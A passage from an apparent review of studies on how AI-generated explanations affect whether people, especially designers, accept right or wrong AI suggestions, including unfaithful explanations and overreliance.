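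The judges also had the figures the explanations were based on, so the text may have added little. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in three other experiments, including one on predicting how the forecast would change if its inputs changed. The estimates were too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit.

In the fifth experiment, the researchers corrupted some of the inputs, for example by entering low electricity use for winter weeks. The forecasting model then produced unreliable forecasts, and the judges had to identify them.

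| Forecasts judged unreliable | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Normal inputs | 5.0% | 1.7% |
| Corrupted inputs | 30.0% | 15.0% |

With explanations, judges caught unreliable forecasts half as often, but they also raised fewer false alarms. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds that a judge would call a forecast unreliable fell by a factor of about three for both kinds of input. The explanations therefore seem to have made judges less suspicious in general, rather than worse at telling good forecasts from bad ones. The same pattern appears in the invented bracket table, where designers accepted more right answers and more wrong ones.

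These explanations were largely faithful, since they reported which inputs had driven the forecast. But the inputs were false, like the mistyped mass of bracket A. More faithful explanations would not prevent this kind of overreliance.

### Whether readers notice unfaithful explanations

A designer might still avoid being misled by an unfaithful explanation if they could tell it was unfaithful. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Nine thought its responses explained somewhat faithfully how it had reached its answers, especially when the responses included sources or worked through a problem step by step. Three others, who all knew language models well, strongly disagreed.

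Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI, DeepSeek R1, had reached its answer. Participants said yes for only 56.5% of the reasoning traces, which R1 had produced before answering, but for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations, even though a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written those for R1's answers.

Participants' helpfulness ratings were weakly related to whether R1's answer was correct. The paper's percentages imply that the answer was wrong in about 45% of the cases where participants found the trace helpful and about 56% of the cases where they didn't. Participants relied on their ratings far more than this small difference justified, accepting 86.7% of the answers with traces they found helpful and 35.6% of the others.

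An older study, *Why Would You Suggest That?* (Sharma and colleagues, 2024), is closer to design because its participants judged headlines suggested by a language model. According to Palod and colleagues' summary, people who saw each response in isolation considered those with unfaithful explanations as trustworthy as those with genuine ones. Designers who receive a single recommendation are in a similar position.

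For the master's thesis *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*, Aziz (2026) asked eight participants to rate how faithful explanations were for 100 decisions about whether a text was hate speech. BERT, a small language model, made the decisions, and a GPT model wrote the explanations. The ratings were almost unrelated to the thesis's measure of actual faithfulness (correlations below 0.03). Participants also trusted explanations of wrong decisions 96% to 98% as much as explanations of right ones.

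However, Aziz measured actual faithfulness by comparing the explanations with the words that human annotators had marked as the reason a text was hateful. Jacovi and Goldberg reject this comparison because the annotators' reasons need not be BERT's. The thesis therefore shows that people's ratings didn't track how well the explanations agreed with the annotators. Whether people can recognise what caused BERT's decisions remains open. A better test would use cases with a planted cause, such as the instruction to minimise print time instead of mass.

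People also seem to tolerate explanations that contain errors. In *Explainability for Transparent Conversational Information-Seeking* (2024), users rated deliberately flawed explanations of a system's confidence and sources only slightly lower than accurate ones. Their ratings of flawed and accurate explanations of the system's limitations did not differ significantly. Users rated responses without explanations as the most useful, possibly because explanations made them more critical.

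Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, tested "bogus explanations", which sound plausible but are unrelated to how the system reached its answer. Eighty people listened to clips of old Eurovision Song Contest entries and guessed whether each had finished first or last. They then saw the predictions of a supposed AI that was right half the time. Half of the participants also saw an explanation for each prediction, which ChatGPT had built around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics.

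The explanations did not make people follow the AI more. Seven of the 40 people who read them switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with 10 of the 40 who saw only predictions. On average, people in both groups switched in 8% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them. This is an exception to the usual finding that explanations increase agreement. It doesn't show that bogus explanations reduce agreement, because a difference of three people could easily be chance. The group with explanations had also been right more often before seeing any advice (70% against 63%), so its members had more reason to keep their first choices.

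The participants don't seem to have recognised the explanations as bogus either. Nobody pointed out that some explanations mentioned the singer's delivery, although participants had read that the AI knew only the artist, country and lyrics. One person noticed that explanations contradicted one another. Among the 31 people who completed a trust questionnaire, those who had read explanations reported somewhat higher trust, although most people in both groups never followed the AI against their own judgement. Self-reported trust is therefore a poor substitute for recording people's decisions.

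The Eurovision listeners may have been less willing to change their answers because they had already committed to them. Kim's participants saw Theta's answer straight away and knew little about the subject, which probably made them easier to influence. A designer who already favours one bracket may behave more like the Eurovision listeners, and one with no opinion yet more like Kim's participants.

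### When checking is cheap or errors are visible

Palod and colleagues, citing Fok and Weld, point out that people who can easily judge an answer themselves don't need an explanation. An explanation can help more when the task is hard to solve but the stated reasons are easy to check. For example, choosing a bracket might require comparing dozens of parts. If the assistant writes "A has a stiffness of 8 kN/mm, so it deflects by 0.5 mm under 4 kN", the designer can look up the stiffness and do the division in less than a minute. If it writes "A offers the best overall balance", the designer has to repeat the whole comparison to check the claim.

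Whether a recommendation is worth checking depends partly on how long the check takes. As a rough example, suppose a designer thinks a recommended bracket has a 20% chance of being wrong, a wrong bracket takes 60 minutes to rework, and a check catches half of the errors. The check then saves an average of 0.2 × 0.5 × 60 = 6 minutes. A 15-minute check isn't worth doing, but it becomes worthwhile if the explanation supplies the figures and shortens it to 3 minutes.

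The same explanation may also convince the designer that the chance of an error is only 5%. The expected saving from checking then falls to 1.5 minutes, so the designer skips even the short check. An explanation can therefore make checking easier but still lead to fewer checks.

Kim's results on sources fit this account. The links were real and mostly led to accurate information, yet 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. Participants who clicked still accepted 63% of Theta's wrong answers, but they answered these questions correctly more often than those who had links and didn't use them (37.0% versus 24.2%). Participants chose whether to click, so part of this difference may be because more careful people clicked. Those who clicked also spent about twice as long on a question (2.11 minutes versus 1.08).

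Participants clicked the links slightly less often when an explanation came with them (25.0% with an explanation against 28.2% without, when Theta was right), but this could be chance. Sun reports a related pattern among people who could consult both an AI's explanation and the evidence behind it. Those who said they relied more on the AI tended to use its explanations more and the evidence less. These are correlations, so they don't show that looking at evidence makes people more sceptical.

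An explanation can also help readers reject a wrong answer if it contains a visible mistake. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that had contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The researchers did not control which explanations contained contradictions, so the three questions may have differed from the other nine in other ways. Participants still usually accepted the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, even though each contradiction was within a single paragraph and required no special knowledge to spot.

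Mistakes in design explanations will often be harder to see. Suppose the brief limits deflection to 0.4 mm. If the assistant writes "A deflects by 0.5 mm, so it meets the limit of 0.4 mm", most designers would notice the error. If it recommends A only "because A is lighter", the explanation is true and consistent but leaves out the deflection, so the designer has to go back to the brief to find the error.

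## How designers use explained suggestions

Few participants in the experiments on explained answers were designers, and few of the questions involved trade-offs. Nandy and colleagues came closer to design work when they asked 90 people to choose between real jet engine brackets with advice from a supposed optimisation model. All had taken at least one university course in structural mechanics, and 82 were still students.

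### Advice on jet engine brackets

Each participant made 30 choices between two brackets. They could rotate 3D models, look at a simulation of how each bracket deformed under load, and compare the main figures on a graph. The 33 participants in 2021 weighed mass against maximum displacement, which is how far the bracket moves under its worst load. Another 57 people in 2023 also had to consider printing time, and about half of them received an explanation with each suggestion.

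Nandy and colleagues ranked 381 brackets from a public design competition to decide which bracket in each pair was better. They found the Pareto frontier of the whole set, removed those brackets, and repeated this with the rest until every bracket had a rank. A bracket removed in a clearly earlier round counted as better, and brackets removed in the same round counted as equally good. The suggestions followed this ranking, with some deliberate errors. The published percentages imply that 15 of the 30 suggestions were right, 6 were wrong, and 9 were arbitrary because the two brackets had the same rank. The advice was right in 71% of the 21 trials that had a better option. Participants knew that the advice could be wrong, but not how often.

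The explanation was a third bracket with its own graph and no written reasons. The interface presented this bracket as a similar design that had helped to determine the suggestion, but the researchers had picked it from the brackets with the same rank as the suggested one, regardless of its shape or figures.

| Median result | Two objectives | Three objectives | Three objectives, with example |
|---|---|---|---|
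| Suggestions followed, where one bracket was better | 57% | 62% | 62% |
| Better bracket chosen after a right suggestion | 73% | 76% | 73% |
| Better bracket chosen after a wrong suggestion | 83% | 67% | 83% |
| Better bracket chosen overall | 76% | 76% | 75% |
| Arbitrary suggestions followed | 78% | 45% | 44% |

Someone who always chose the better bracket would have followed 71% of the suggestions in the first row. The participants followed significantly fewer, so Nandy and colleagues conclude that they underused the advice.

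However, people who ignored the advice would have produced similar figures. Someone who chose the better bracket 76% of the time on their own would agree with 0.76 × 15 + 0.24 × 6 = 12.84 of the 21 suggestions, or 61%. The experiments had no group without advice, so they can't show whether participants considered the suggestions and rejected them or decided for themselves. Either way, participants missed some good advice, although following every suggestion would have lowered their accuracy from about 76% to 71%.

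With two objectives, participants were more accurate after wrong suggestions than after right ones. This would be strange if the suggestions had influenced them much. The pairs with wrong suggestions may simply have been easier. Nandy and colleagues tried to balance the pairs, but they did not show some participants the right suggestion and others the wrong one for the same pair. The difference was no longer significant in a statistical model that allowed for variation between pairs.

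### When a wrong choice reflects different priorities

Some of the apparent errors may have been sensible choices. Suppose a catalogue contains brackets A and B from the earlier example, plus several others. The first of these is lighter and stiffer than B, each one after it is lighter and stiffer than the one before, and all are heavier than A. This ranking would put A well ahead of B, because several brackets beat B on both weight and stiffness and none beats A on both. But an engineer who needs stiffness and is offered only A and B might reasonably choose B, which Nandy and colleagues would count as the wrong answer.

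When there were three objectives, participants often ignored a correct suggestion if the suggested bracket was lighter and faster to print but deformed more. Some wrote that they prioritized strength because the part would be used on an aircraft. Others considered factors that the ranking left out, such as how stress was distributed through the bracket.

One participant who saw the example brackets worked out that the model weighted all the objectives equally, but still scored lower than others, probably because they preferred to put one objective first. Understanding how a model chooses can therefore give a designer a reason to disagree with it.

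Participants' tendency to follow arbitrary advice is harder to interpret. With two objectives, the median participant followed 78% of the suggestions between equally ranked brackets, compared with 50% expected by chance. They followed such advice most often when the brackets differed widely in both mass and displacement, which made the trade-off hard to judge. One of the most accurate participants reported relying on the model when unsure. With three objectives, the tendency disappeared. Nandy and colleagues suggest that people with only two figures may have had too little information to decide, and one accurate participant in the later experiment used the third figure to settle close cases.

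The two experiments were also run more than two years apart, with different people and brackets, so the number of objectives may not be the cause. There were only nine arbitrary suggestions, and if most of them happened to favour the more appealing bracket, participants could have agreed with them without being influenced. Nandy and colleagues found that people usually followed the suggestion even when the suggested bracket deformed more, which makes a simple preference for strength unlikely. But participants may have shared a preference for something else, such as a bracket's shape. To rule this out, the researchers would have had to suggest the other bracket to half of the participants.

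Position had some influence on people too. In the three-objective experiment, participants' odds of taking a suggestion were about 2.2 times higher when the suggested bracket was on the left.

The example brackets had no significant effect on whether people followed suggestions or chose the better bracket. Fifteen participants said the examples had helped to explain the suggestions, and 14 said they had not. One complained that the example had little to do with the bracket it was meant to explain, which is understandable given how the researchers chose it. Participants who saw examples estimated the model's accuracy at 60%, compared with 70% in the other groups.

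This result provides little evidence about explanations in text. It doesn't even rule out a moderate effect of examples, because each group saw only about 170 wrong suggestions in total. A difference of 9 percentage points between groups in how often people accepted them could be due to chance, and so could a larger one if each person's choices tend to be alike.

### A language model that explains the last step

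In *Cooperative Design Optimization through Natural Language Interaction*, Niwa, Koyama and colleagues (2025) tested a tool that, unlike an example bracket, states reasons designers can compare with their own. The designer adjusts five settings of a web application, such as text size or ad density, to improve two measures, such as revenue and user ratings. These measures usually conflict, so the aim is to find several good compromises in few tests.

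The tool combines *Bayesian optimisation* with a language model. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the results so far and proposes eight candidate settings at a time that look promising or would be informative to test. The language model then reads the task description, the earlier results, the predicted performance of each candidate and any request the designer has typed. It picks one of the eight and gives a reason.

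The explanation can cover only this last step. Suppose the tool proposed brackets instead, and all eight candidates weighed between 230 g and 250 g. The language model could explain that it picked the stiffest of the eight because the designer had asked for stiffness. It couldn't explain why none of them weighed 300 g, because the optimiser made that decision and passed on only the candidates and some figures about them. A designer who reads "this is the stiffest option" might think the tool had compared every possible bracket.

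Participants ran into this limit when they asked for exact values. If none of the eight candidates met a request, the language model still had to pick one. One participant found that describing the desired result worked better than asking to change a particular setting.

In a simulation, Niwa and colleagues alternately requested improvements in each of two measures, and the tool's suggestions moved in the requested direction. This is evidence that the language model responds to requests, but it doesn't show that the reasons it writes are faithful. The model could respond to a request and still choose between two suitable candidates because of their order in the list.

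In the main study, 18 people with experience of interface design or related work used the tool and two alternatives. In one, they set everything themselves with sliders. In the other, the optimiser chose the settings and they could not change them. The study used formulas instead of real user tests, so results arrived within seconds.

Participants felt more in control with the language model than with the optimiser alone, but no more than when they worked by hand. The optimiser alone found the best designs. Niwa and colleagues compared designs by *hypervolume*, which increases as a set of designs achieves better combinations of the two measures. Hypervolume was significantly higher for the optimiser alone than for the version with the language model, which did not differ significantly from manual design (p = 0.071). Even so, 12 people preferred the version with the language model, while three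 preferred the optimiser alone and three preferred working by hand.

The loss in performance comes from letting the designer intervene. The optimiser alone always tests the candidate with the highest predicted value, but the language model may choose a different one to satisfy the designer's request.

None of these differences can be attributed to the explanations, because the preferred version also let people type requests and move sliders, and the optimiser-only version allowed neither. People felt just as much in control when they designed manually, without any explanations, so the sliders alone may account for that result.

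### Reassurance from matching reasons

In interviews, some participants said they used the explanations to plan what to try next. One said it was reassuring that the AI's reasoning matched their own, and another found unexpected suggestions easier to accept when they came with a reason.

If a designer already prefers bracket A and the assistant recommends it "because A is lighter", the explanation can make the designer more confident but doesn't change the decision. The explanation matters more when the designer prefers B, because it may change their mind, rightly or wrongly. Niwa and colleagues did not record how often either case occurred.

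A tool's reason that matches the designer's may also be weak evidence that the tool reached the same conclusion independently, because the designer's request was part of the language model's input. If a designer types "I want larger text", the model's explanation can easily repeat that reason and state that the chosen candidate has larger text. The bracket assistant could do the same for a designer who mentions in the brief that weight is a concern.

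An explanation that doesn't match the designer's request can be more informative than one that does. One participant had asked for better user ratings, but the explanation mentioned an increase in advertising. The participant noticed that the tool was still adding advertisements, and then found that they hurt the ratings less than expected. The mismatch was useful because the participant could compare the explanation with both the settings and the result. Other participants found the explanations too general or too long to be useful.

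Niwa and colleagues expected text explanations to increase trust. They compared their tool with an earlier one in which designers mark ranges of settings that the optimiser must avoid. Twelve new participants found the language-model version less demanding, and eight preferred it, but their trust ratings for the two tools did not differ significantly. They also felt more in control with the earlier tool. Some doubted that the language model was following their requests, whereas the earlier tool let them see which settings they had excluded. With only 12 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in trust. But the participants' comments suggest that people may be more convinced by seeing a tool's restrictions than by reading a sentence about what it has done.

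### Professionals who get a score without reasons

Employees may have to follow suggestions that participants in a study could ignore without consequences. Ogawa, Okafuji and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Collaboration between Professional Designers and Decision-making AI*, interviewed 12 graphic designers at an online advertising company in Japan. For about four years, the company had used an AI system that scores each advertisement on its predicted performance. The system isn't a language model and doesn't give reasons. Designers normally had to keep revising an advertisement until it scored higher than the best one already running in that project.

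Several designers wanted to know why the system had scored a design poorly. One said that without reasons, they could only improve it by trial and error. Another found it stressful that the system rejected designs without indicating what was wrong, and felt it gave them no chance to grow as a designer. Ten of the 12 complained about the time they spent on small adjustments to reach a winning score.

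These comments show a demand for explanations, but not what effect explanations would have. A reason such as "the text is too small" could save a designer several attempts, or misdirect their effort if the text had little to do with the score.

The designers also used the score to justify their choices. When the sales team asked why they had chosen an image, two could answer that the AI had rated it highly. One said that the score gave them the confidence to present a bold idea. But others worried that designers were leaving part of their thinking to the AI and might lose the ability to explain their own choices. A fluent text explanation could make it even easier to leave that thinking to the AI. A designer could paste "because A is lighter" into a report without comparing the brackets, and a colleague would have no way to tell.

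How often these designers accepted the system's judgement is weak evidence of whether they trusted it. One said they no longer thought a high score mattered much but still made sure to pass the threshold because that was the rule. Another stopped at the threshold because they had no time to do more. In an experiment that recorded only their decisions, both would appear to rely on the AI.

Three of the study's four researchers work for the parent company that developed the system, and the designers' manager chose which of them to interview. The researchers promised confidentiality and asked managers not to hold the designers' comments against them. The designers were openly critical, but some may still have held back.

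### Tools that argue with the designer

Designers in another study asked for the kind of justification that the advertising system lacked. In *CritiqueCrew*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 15 designers, product managers and engineers about how they review designs. One interaction designer said that an AI would earn their trust by justifying its recommendations. Another participant wanted an adviser that did not interfere with their decisions, and said that irrelevant output immediately damages an AI's credibility. The participants had not used the tool they were describing, so their answers are evidence of what they wanted but not of how explanations would affect them.

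Chen and colleagues then built the tool as an add-on for Figma, a program for designing interfaces. GPT-4o reviews a design separately from the viewpoints of user experience, product management and engineering. Each criticism comes with a rationale and a proposed change, which the designer can preview and apply with one click. The tool also points out conflicts, such as when a button in the brand's colour would attract more attention but be harder to read. Designers can ask any of the three roles for more detail.

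In each of two studies, 24 professional designers had 20 minutes per tool to find and fix about 16 problems that the researchers had planted in a design. The first study compared CritiqueCrew with SpecAI, an existing add-on that lists problems. The second, with different designers, compared it with a version of CritiqueCrew that had the same controls but a single general reviewer.

| | SpecAI | CritiqueCrew, first study | Single reviewer | CritiqueCrew, second study |
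|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems fixed | 8.0 | 9.6 | 9.9 | 11.1 |
| Experts' rating of the design (1 to 7) | 4.3 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| Designers' trust (1 to 5) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 2.7 | 2.9 |

The differences within each study were all significant. The test may have favoured CritiqueCrew, because the researchers chose the planted problems to cover the three roles. The trust ratings also seem to depend on the setting, because the full tool scored 3.8 in one study and 2.9 in the other, which had different designers and designs.

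The first study changed the explanations, the dialogue and the one-click fixes at once. Both versions in the second study gave rationales and differed in how the tool divides and coordinates its criticism. Neither study shows what the rationales contributed. Chen and colleagues did not report how often designers accepted a wrong criticism, although they warn that one-click fixes could make a model's errors more harmful.

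One designer complained that SpecAI's vague feedback had forced them to spend time thinking about whether there was really a problem. Chen and colleagues present this as a weakness of the older tool. But a designer who thinks about whether a problem is real is checking the advice, and a clear rationale might lead them to skip that step. Skipping it saves time if the criticism is right, but removes a chance to notice the error if it is wrong.

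Some participants rejected advice. One said they would not follow some of the suggestions, but that the disagreement between roles had given them a new idea. Another found the range of viewpoints too much for a simple task and did not want an engineer's opinion at that stage.

### Pairs of software designers

Designers working in pairs also have each other's judgement. In *The Role of LLMs in Collaborative Software Design* (Jackson, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 18 pairs of software professionals had up to 90 minutes to design an app for finding bicycle parking on a university campus. They could use GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early chat model, as much or as little as they liked. The participants averaged 11 years of experience, but only three of the 36 had used a language model for software design before. The sessions took place between September 2023 and February 2024, so both the model and the participants'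 habits are dated.

Two pairs never used the model. Others asked it for information or had it generate parts of the design, and one pair produced their entire design in the chat. Because reliance varied this much among pairs with the same model and task, an average acceptance rate would probably hide large differences between them.

According to Jackson and colleagues, the professionals examined the model's responses critically, which often gave them insights into their design. But some pairs settled on an early idea and explored fewer alternatives afterwards. A pair could therefore check every detail of a proposed database without asking whether a different structure would suit the app better. Similarly, a designer using the bracket assistant might carefully check whether A was lighter than B but not look for a third bracket.

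Some partners entered similar prompts in separate chats to compare the responses. This is a simple way to discover that a model's suggestions vary between runs, and it would also have exposed a bracket assistant that recommends A in one chat and B in the other. But one pair's designs began to diverge while working in separate chats, so they switched to a shared chat where one partner entered all the prompts.

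### Confidence after an error

A designer who works with an assistant for months will also judge its explanations by its past mistakes. Carnegie Mellon University's *Human designers’ dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate* summarises a study by Chong and colleagues in which people designed trusses (frameworks of connected bars) with suggestions from an AI. Their confidence in the AI changed when it performed poorly but not when it performed well. Nandy and colleagues, describing the same study, say that confidence started high, stayed stable with an AI that was right 80% of the time and fell quickly with one that was right 20% of the time.

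At first, the AI's accuracy did not affect participants' confidence in themselves. When the accuracy changed during the task, their self-confidence fell, whether the AI had become better or worse. Participants also tended to draw wrong conclusions from the feedback.

Surprisingly, people with more confidence in the AI were less likely to accept its suggestions, while people with more confidence in themselves were more likely to. In a similar study with chess positions, a poorly performing AI lowered people's self-confidence, and those who lost it could begin to rely on the AI's poor suggestions. Nandy and colleagues suspect that differences between the tasks explain why the results conflict. An explanation that makes a designer more confident in an assistant may therefore not lead them to accept more of its suggestions.

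The advertising designers' trust also rose when a highly scored advertisement did well and fell when one did badly. But a few results are a poor guide to a system's accuracy. If the higher-scoring of two advertisements performs better 70% of the time, a designer who follows five such comparisons has about a 16% chance of seeing the score fail at least three times and about a 17% chance of seeing it succeed every time. Two designers could therefore form opposite opinions of the same system based on the results they saw.

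Chong and colleagues varied the AI's accuracy but not its explanations, so applying their findings to explained advice is partly guesswork. If mistakes lower confidence more than successes raise it, it matters when designers discover them. An explanation that contains a figure, such as "A deflects by 0.5 mm", can reveal an error before anyone prints the bracket. The designer then avoids that error but may also become more suspicious of the assistant's next suggestion, even if it is right. With "A offers the best overall balance", the designer may not discover the error until the part fails a test months later, and may go on trusting the assistant until then.

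### Why the settings might differ

Participants in the bracket experiments didn't take good advice, while some designers in Niwa's interviews felt reassured. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because a designer can feel reassured by advice that matches their opinion and still reject advice that doesn't.

Accepting a suggestion was a final choice in the bracket task, but in Niwa's tool it meant testing some settings that the designer could change again afterwards. A rough test took three seconds. People can be much more open to a suggestion when trying it takes almost no time or effort.

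Differences in expertise don't explain the results well. At the advertising company, one of the most experienced designers distrusted the AI most, while a designer who had joined without experience said it made up for what they lacked. That fits earlier findings cited by Nandy and colleagues that experts tend to discount advice from algorithms. But the people who kept to their own judgement about brackets were mostly students, and their self-rated knowledge of structural mechanics was not significantly related to how often they chose the better bracket. No study here gave the same task and advice to both beginners and experts.

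The effort of checking seems a more promising explanation. Participants in the bracket task had the figures in front of them, so they could often decide without help. With two objectives, they followed arbitrary advice most when the comparison was difficult. But adding printing time as a third objective should have made comparisons harder, and arbitrary advice no longer influenced their choices. Nandy and colleagues note that the brackets in the later pairs may have differed more in quality, which would have made some choices easier.

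The kind of explanation probably matters too, because a designer can recognise their own thinking in a sentence but hardly in a picture of another bracket. When people answered factual questions, text explanations made them agree more often with both right and wrong answers. The same could happen with brackets, but none of these studies tested it.

| Study | Explanation | Compared with no explanation | Counted wrong suggestions accepted |
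|---|---|---|---|
| Nandy and colleagues | Example bracket | Yes | Yes |
| Niwa and colleagues | Text from a language model | Only together with other features | No |
| Ogawa and colleagues | None, only a score | No | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Text from several roles | No | No |
| Jackson and colleagues | Whatever the chat model wrote | No | No |

Only one experiment isolated the effect of explanations and counted errors, and its explanations contained no text. The studies that used text explanations did neither, and none of the studies tested whether the explanations were faithful. So no one has measured how often designers accept a wrong suggestion because a language model has explained it, or whether a faithful explanation would protect them better than an unfaithful one.

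Nandy's brackets would suit an experiment on the first of these. One group of designers could see only the suggestion, a second could also see the example bracket, and a third could instead see the suggestion with a sentence such as "because A is lighter". For each pair of brackets, half of each group would see A suggested and half would see B, which would separate the influence of the advice from the appeal of the bracket. The designers should say beforehand how much stiffness they would give up to save a gram. The researchers could then count a choice as an error when it conflicts with the designer's own priorities, rather than with a ranking that weights all objectives equally.

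## Ways of presenting and checking explanations

Researchers have tried to make explanations more helpful and less likely to mislead. Two-sided explanations and links to sources have shown some promise. Other methods change when people see an explanation, how certain it sounds, what evidence comes with it, or how much of the reasoning they can edit.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

In one technique, a person sees the same case as the system and makes a prediction before seeing the system's output. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes this as *cognitive forcing* and cites a 2021 paper by Buçinca and colleagues, which reported that it can reduce overreliance. For example, a designer could compare brackets and choose one before the assistant's recommendation appears, and then weigh the assistant's explanation, "because A is lighter", against their own reasons.

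People who have committed to an answer may also ignore good advice, as the Eurovision listeners may have done.

Whether more caution helps depends on how often the assistant is right. Let a be the share of its recommendations that are right, d_r the drop in acceptance of right recommendations and d_w the drop in acceptance of wrong ones. When one of two brackets is clearly better, deciding first leads to more good choices only if

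(1 − a) × d_w > a × d_r

In the earlier invented example, designers who read explanations accepted 84% of right recommendations and 60% of wrong ones. Suppose deciding first lowers these rates to 80% and 45%. If half of the recommendations are right, the share of good choices rises from 62% to 67.5%. If 90% are right, it falls from 79.6% to 77.5%, even though designers have become better at telling right advice from wrong. With an assistant that reliable, the share of good choices rises only if acceptance of wrong advice falls more than nine times as much as acceptance of right advice. The same is true of any remedy that makes people more sceptical.

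When neither bracket is clearly better, it may help a designer more to write down a trade-off beforehand than a choice. Suppose the designer has noted that one more kN/mm of stiffness is worth an extra 15 g. Choosing A saves only 10 g for each kN/mm lost, so the designer can see that A saves too little mass to justify the lost stiffness, however well the assistant argues for it. This takes a few minutes and requires the designer to know roughly what stiffness is worth in the product.

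### Certainty and timing

A sentence about certainty can change people's decisions even if it carries no information. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, showed 68 people a language model's answers to factual questions, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast. Each answer came with a step-by-step rationale. Half of the rationales were sound. The others reached the same right answer but contained an error, such as placing Miami in California. Some rationales ended with a sentence expressing certainty, some with one expressing hesitation, and some with neither.

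| | Answers accepted | Confidence in own decision (1 to 7) | Trust in the answer (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 96% | 5.96 | 4.14 |
| No cue | 91% | 5.59 | 3.97 |
| Hesitant | 84% | 5.31 | 3.75 |
| Sound rationale | 94% | 5.77 | 4.09 |
| Flawed rationale | 86% | 5.47 | 3.81 |

Since the answers were right whatever the rationale, the drop from 94% to 86% is an increase in underreliance. Participants had a sensible reason to be suspicious, but they rejected right answers. The same would happen if an assistant recommended the better bracket but got a figure wrong in its explanation. Because the experiment included no wrong answers, it can't show whether a confident tone increases overreliance.

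Warren and colleagues chose cases so that half of an AI system's predictions were wrong, both when its certainty score was above 50% and when it was lower. The score was therefore useless as a guide, but participants still used 62.6% of the predictions with scores above 50% and 46.5% of those with lower scores.

A certainty statement helps a designer only if the assistant is right more often when it sounds certain. A team could check this by sorting past recommendations into confident and hesitant ones and comparing how often each group was right. If 72 of 90 confident recommendations and 8 of 10 hesitant ones turned out right, both groups were right 80% of the time, and the wording didn't help designers tell which recommendations were more likely to be right.

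Sun and colleagues also varied when the rationale appeared. One group saw it with the answer, another after a short delay, and a third only after clicking a button. The groups accepted 89%, 95% and 88% of the answers, respectively, and the differences were not statistically significant. Each group had only 22 or 23 people, so a gap of nearly nine percentage points between two groups could be chance. None of the formats made people decide before they saw the answer, so the result isn't evidence against cognitive forcing.

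Every group in Sun and colleagues' experiment had access to a rationale, so the experiment can't support the claim in their discussion that flawed rationales reduced trust more than showing no rationale. Participants preferred rationales with separate steps, so that they could find where an error came in, and some wanted a summary they could expand. Sun and colleagues recommend both features but did not test whether either improves decisions.

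### Evidence beside the explanation

If an explanation cites a stiffness of 8 kN/mm, the designer could have the simulation report open beside it. Warren and colleagues tested this arrangement in fact-checking. Their study is also a chapter of the doctoral thesis by Sun (a different Sun from the one who led the certainty study).

The 208 participants each judged eight claims using predictions from the language model Qwen2.5-14B. Half of the predictions were wrong. For each claim, participants could use the prediction or "do more research". Everyone could open two evidence documents without leaving the page. One group saw only the prediction and its certainty score. A second group also read an explanation of the prediction, and a third read an explanation of the model's uncertainty, for example that two passages in the evidence conflicted.

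| | Prediction only | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right predictions used | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Wrong predictions used | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Participants who opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |
| Rated usefulness of the explanation (1 to 7) | 4.70 | 5.12 | 4.98 |

The type of explanation had no significant effect on whether people used the predictions. Participants still rated verdict explanations as more useful than the bare restatement that the first group read, so the ratings reflected something other than better decisions. People with explanations also opened less of the evidence. That saves time if the explanation summarises the evidence correctly, but a designer who stops reading the simulation report will miss any errors in the explanation.

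All three groups in Warren and colleagues' experiment had access to the evidence, so the experiment doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that this access enabled people to evaluate the system successfully. People accepted far fewer wrong answers than in Kim's study, where the sources were behind links, but the tasks also differed. In Warren's, someone who was unsure could choose "do more research" without having to say that the prediction was false.

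Evidence may also make the assistant unnecessary. In a pilot that asked whether claims were true, the first three participants often read the documents and ignored the predictions and explanations. The researchers then changed the question and set a limit of five minutes per claim. A designer who has all the figures and plenty of time may likewise gain little from a recommendation.

The documents didn't name their sources, and some participants took statistics as a sign of reliability. This matters for design explanations, which are full of numbers. The designer needs to know whether a figure of 8 kN/mm came from a physical test, a simulation or the model's guess.

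Warren and colleagues describe another proposal, *evaluative AI*, in which the system gives evidence for and against each option but doesn't recommend one. For the brackets, it would list A's lower mass and shorter print time and B's higher stiffness. The designer can't simply accept a recommendation by default, but the system could still influence the choice by leaving out evidence. Warren and colleagues note that few studies have tested such ideas with people.

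### Tools that improved the designs

Some design tools let people change a model's reasoning as well as read it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DesignerlyLoop*, first interviewed eight designers about working with chatbots. One complained about having to "accept the whole reasoning chain or start over" when only one assumption needed changing.

The tool DesignerlyLoop has two canvases. On the first, the designer arranges goals, constraints and ideas as connected boxes. Opening a box brings up the second canvas, where GPT-4o writes a chain of reasoning steps about that part of the design. The designer can rewrite, delete, reorder or regenerate individual steps, and send the results back to the first canvas, where they become input for later suggestions.

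A bracket designer could replace the step "a low mass matters most" with "stiffness matters most" and ask for a new recommendation. If the assistant then picks bracket B, the step affects its choice. This is similar to the tests that edit a reasoning trace. But GPT-4o writes the chain because the tool prompts it to, and the study doesn't show that the chain describes how the model would otherwise have reached a suggestion. For example, the model could prefer the first bracket listed, and that preference could remain whatever the designer changes in the chain.

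Twenty professional designers worked on the same problem for 30 minutes with DesignerlyLoop and 30 minutes with a similar canvas that used the same model but had no editable reasoning. Half started with each tool. Experts rated the concepts from DesignerlyLoop as significantly more useful (p = 0.004) and better overall (p = 0.006). The designers rated these concepts as more novel and reported more trust and control. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the interface increased cognitive load, and some participants thought extensive branching would slow work that needs a quick decision.

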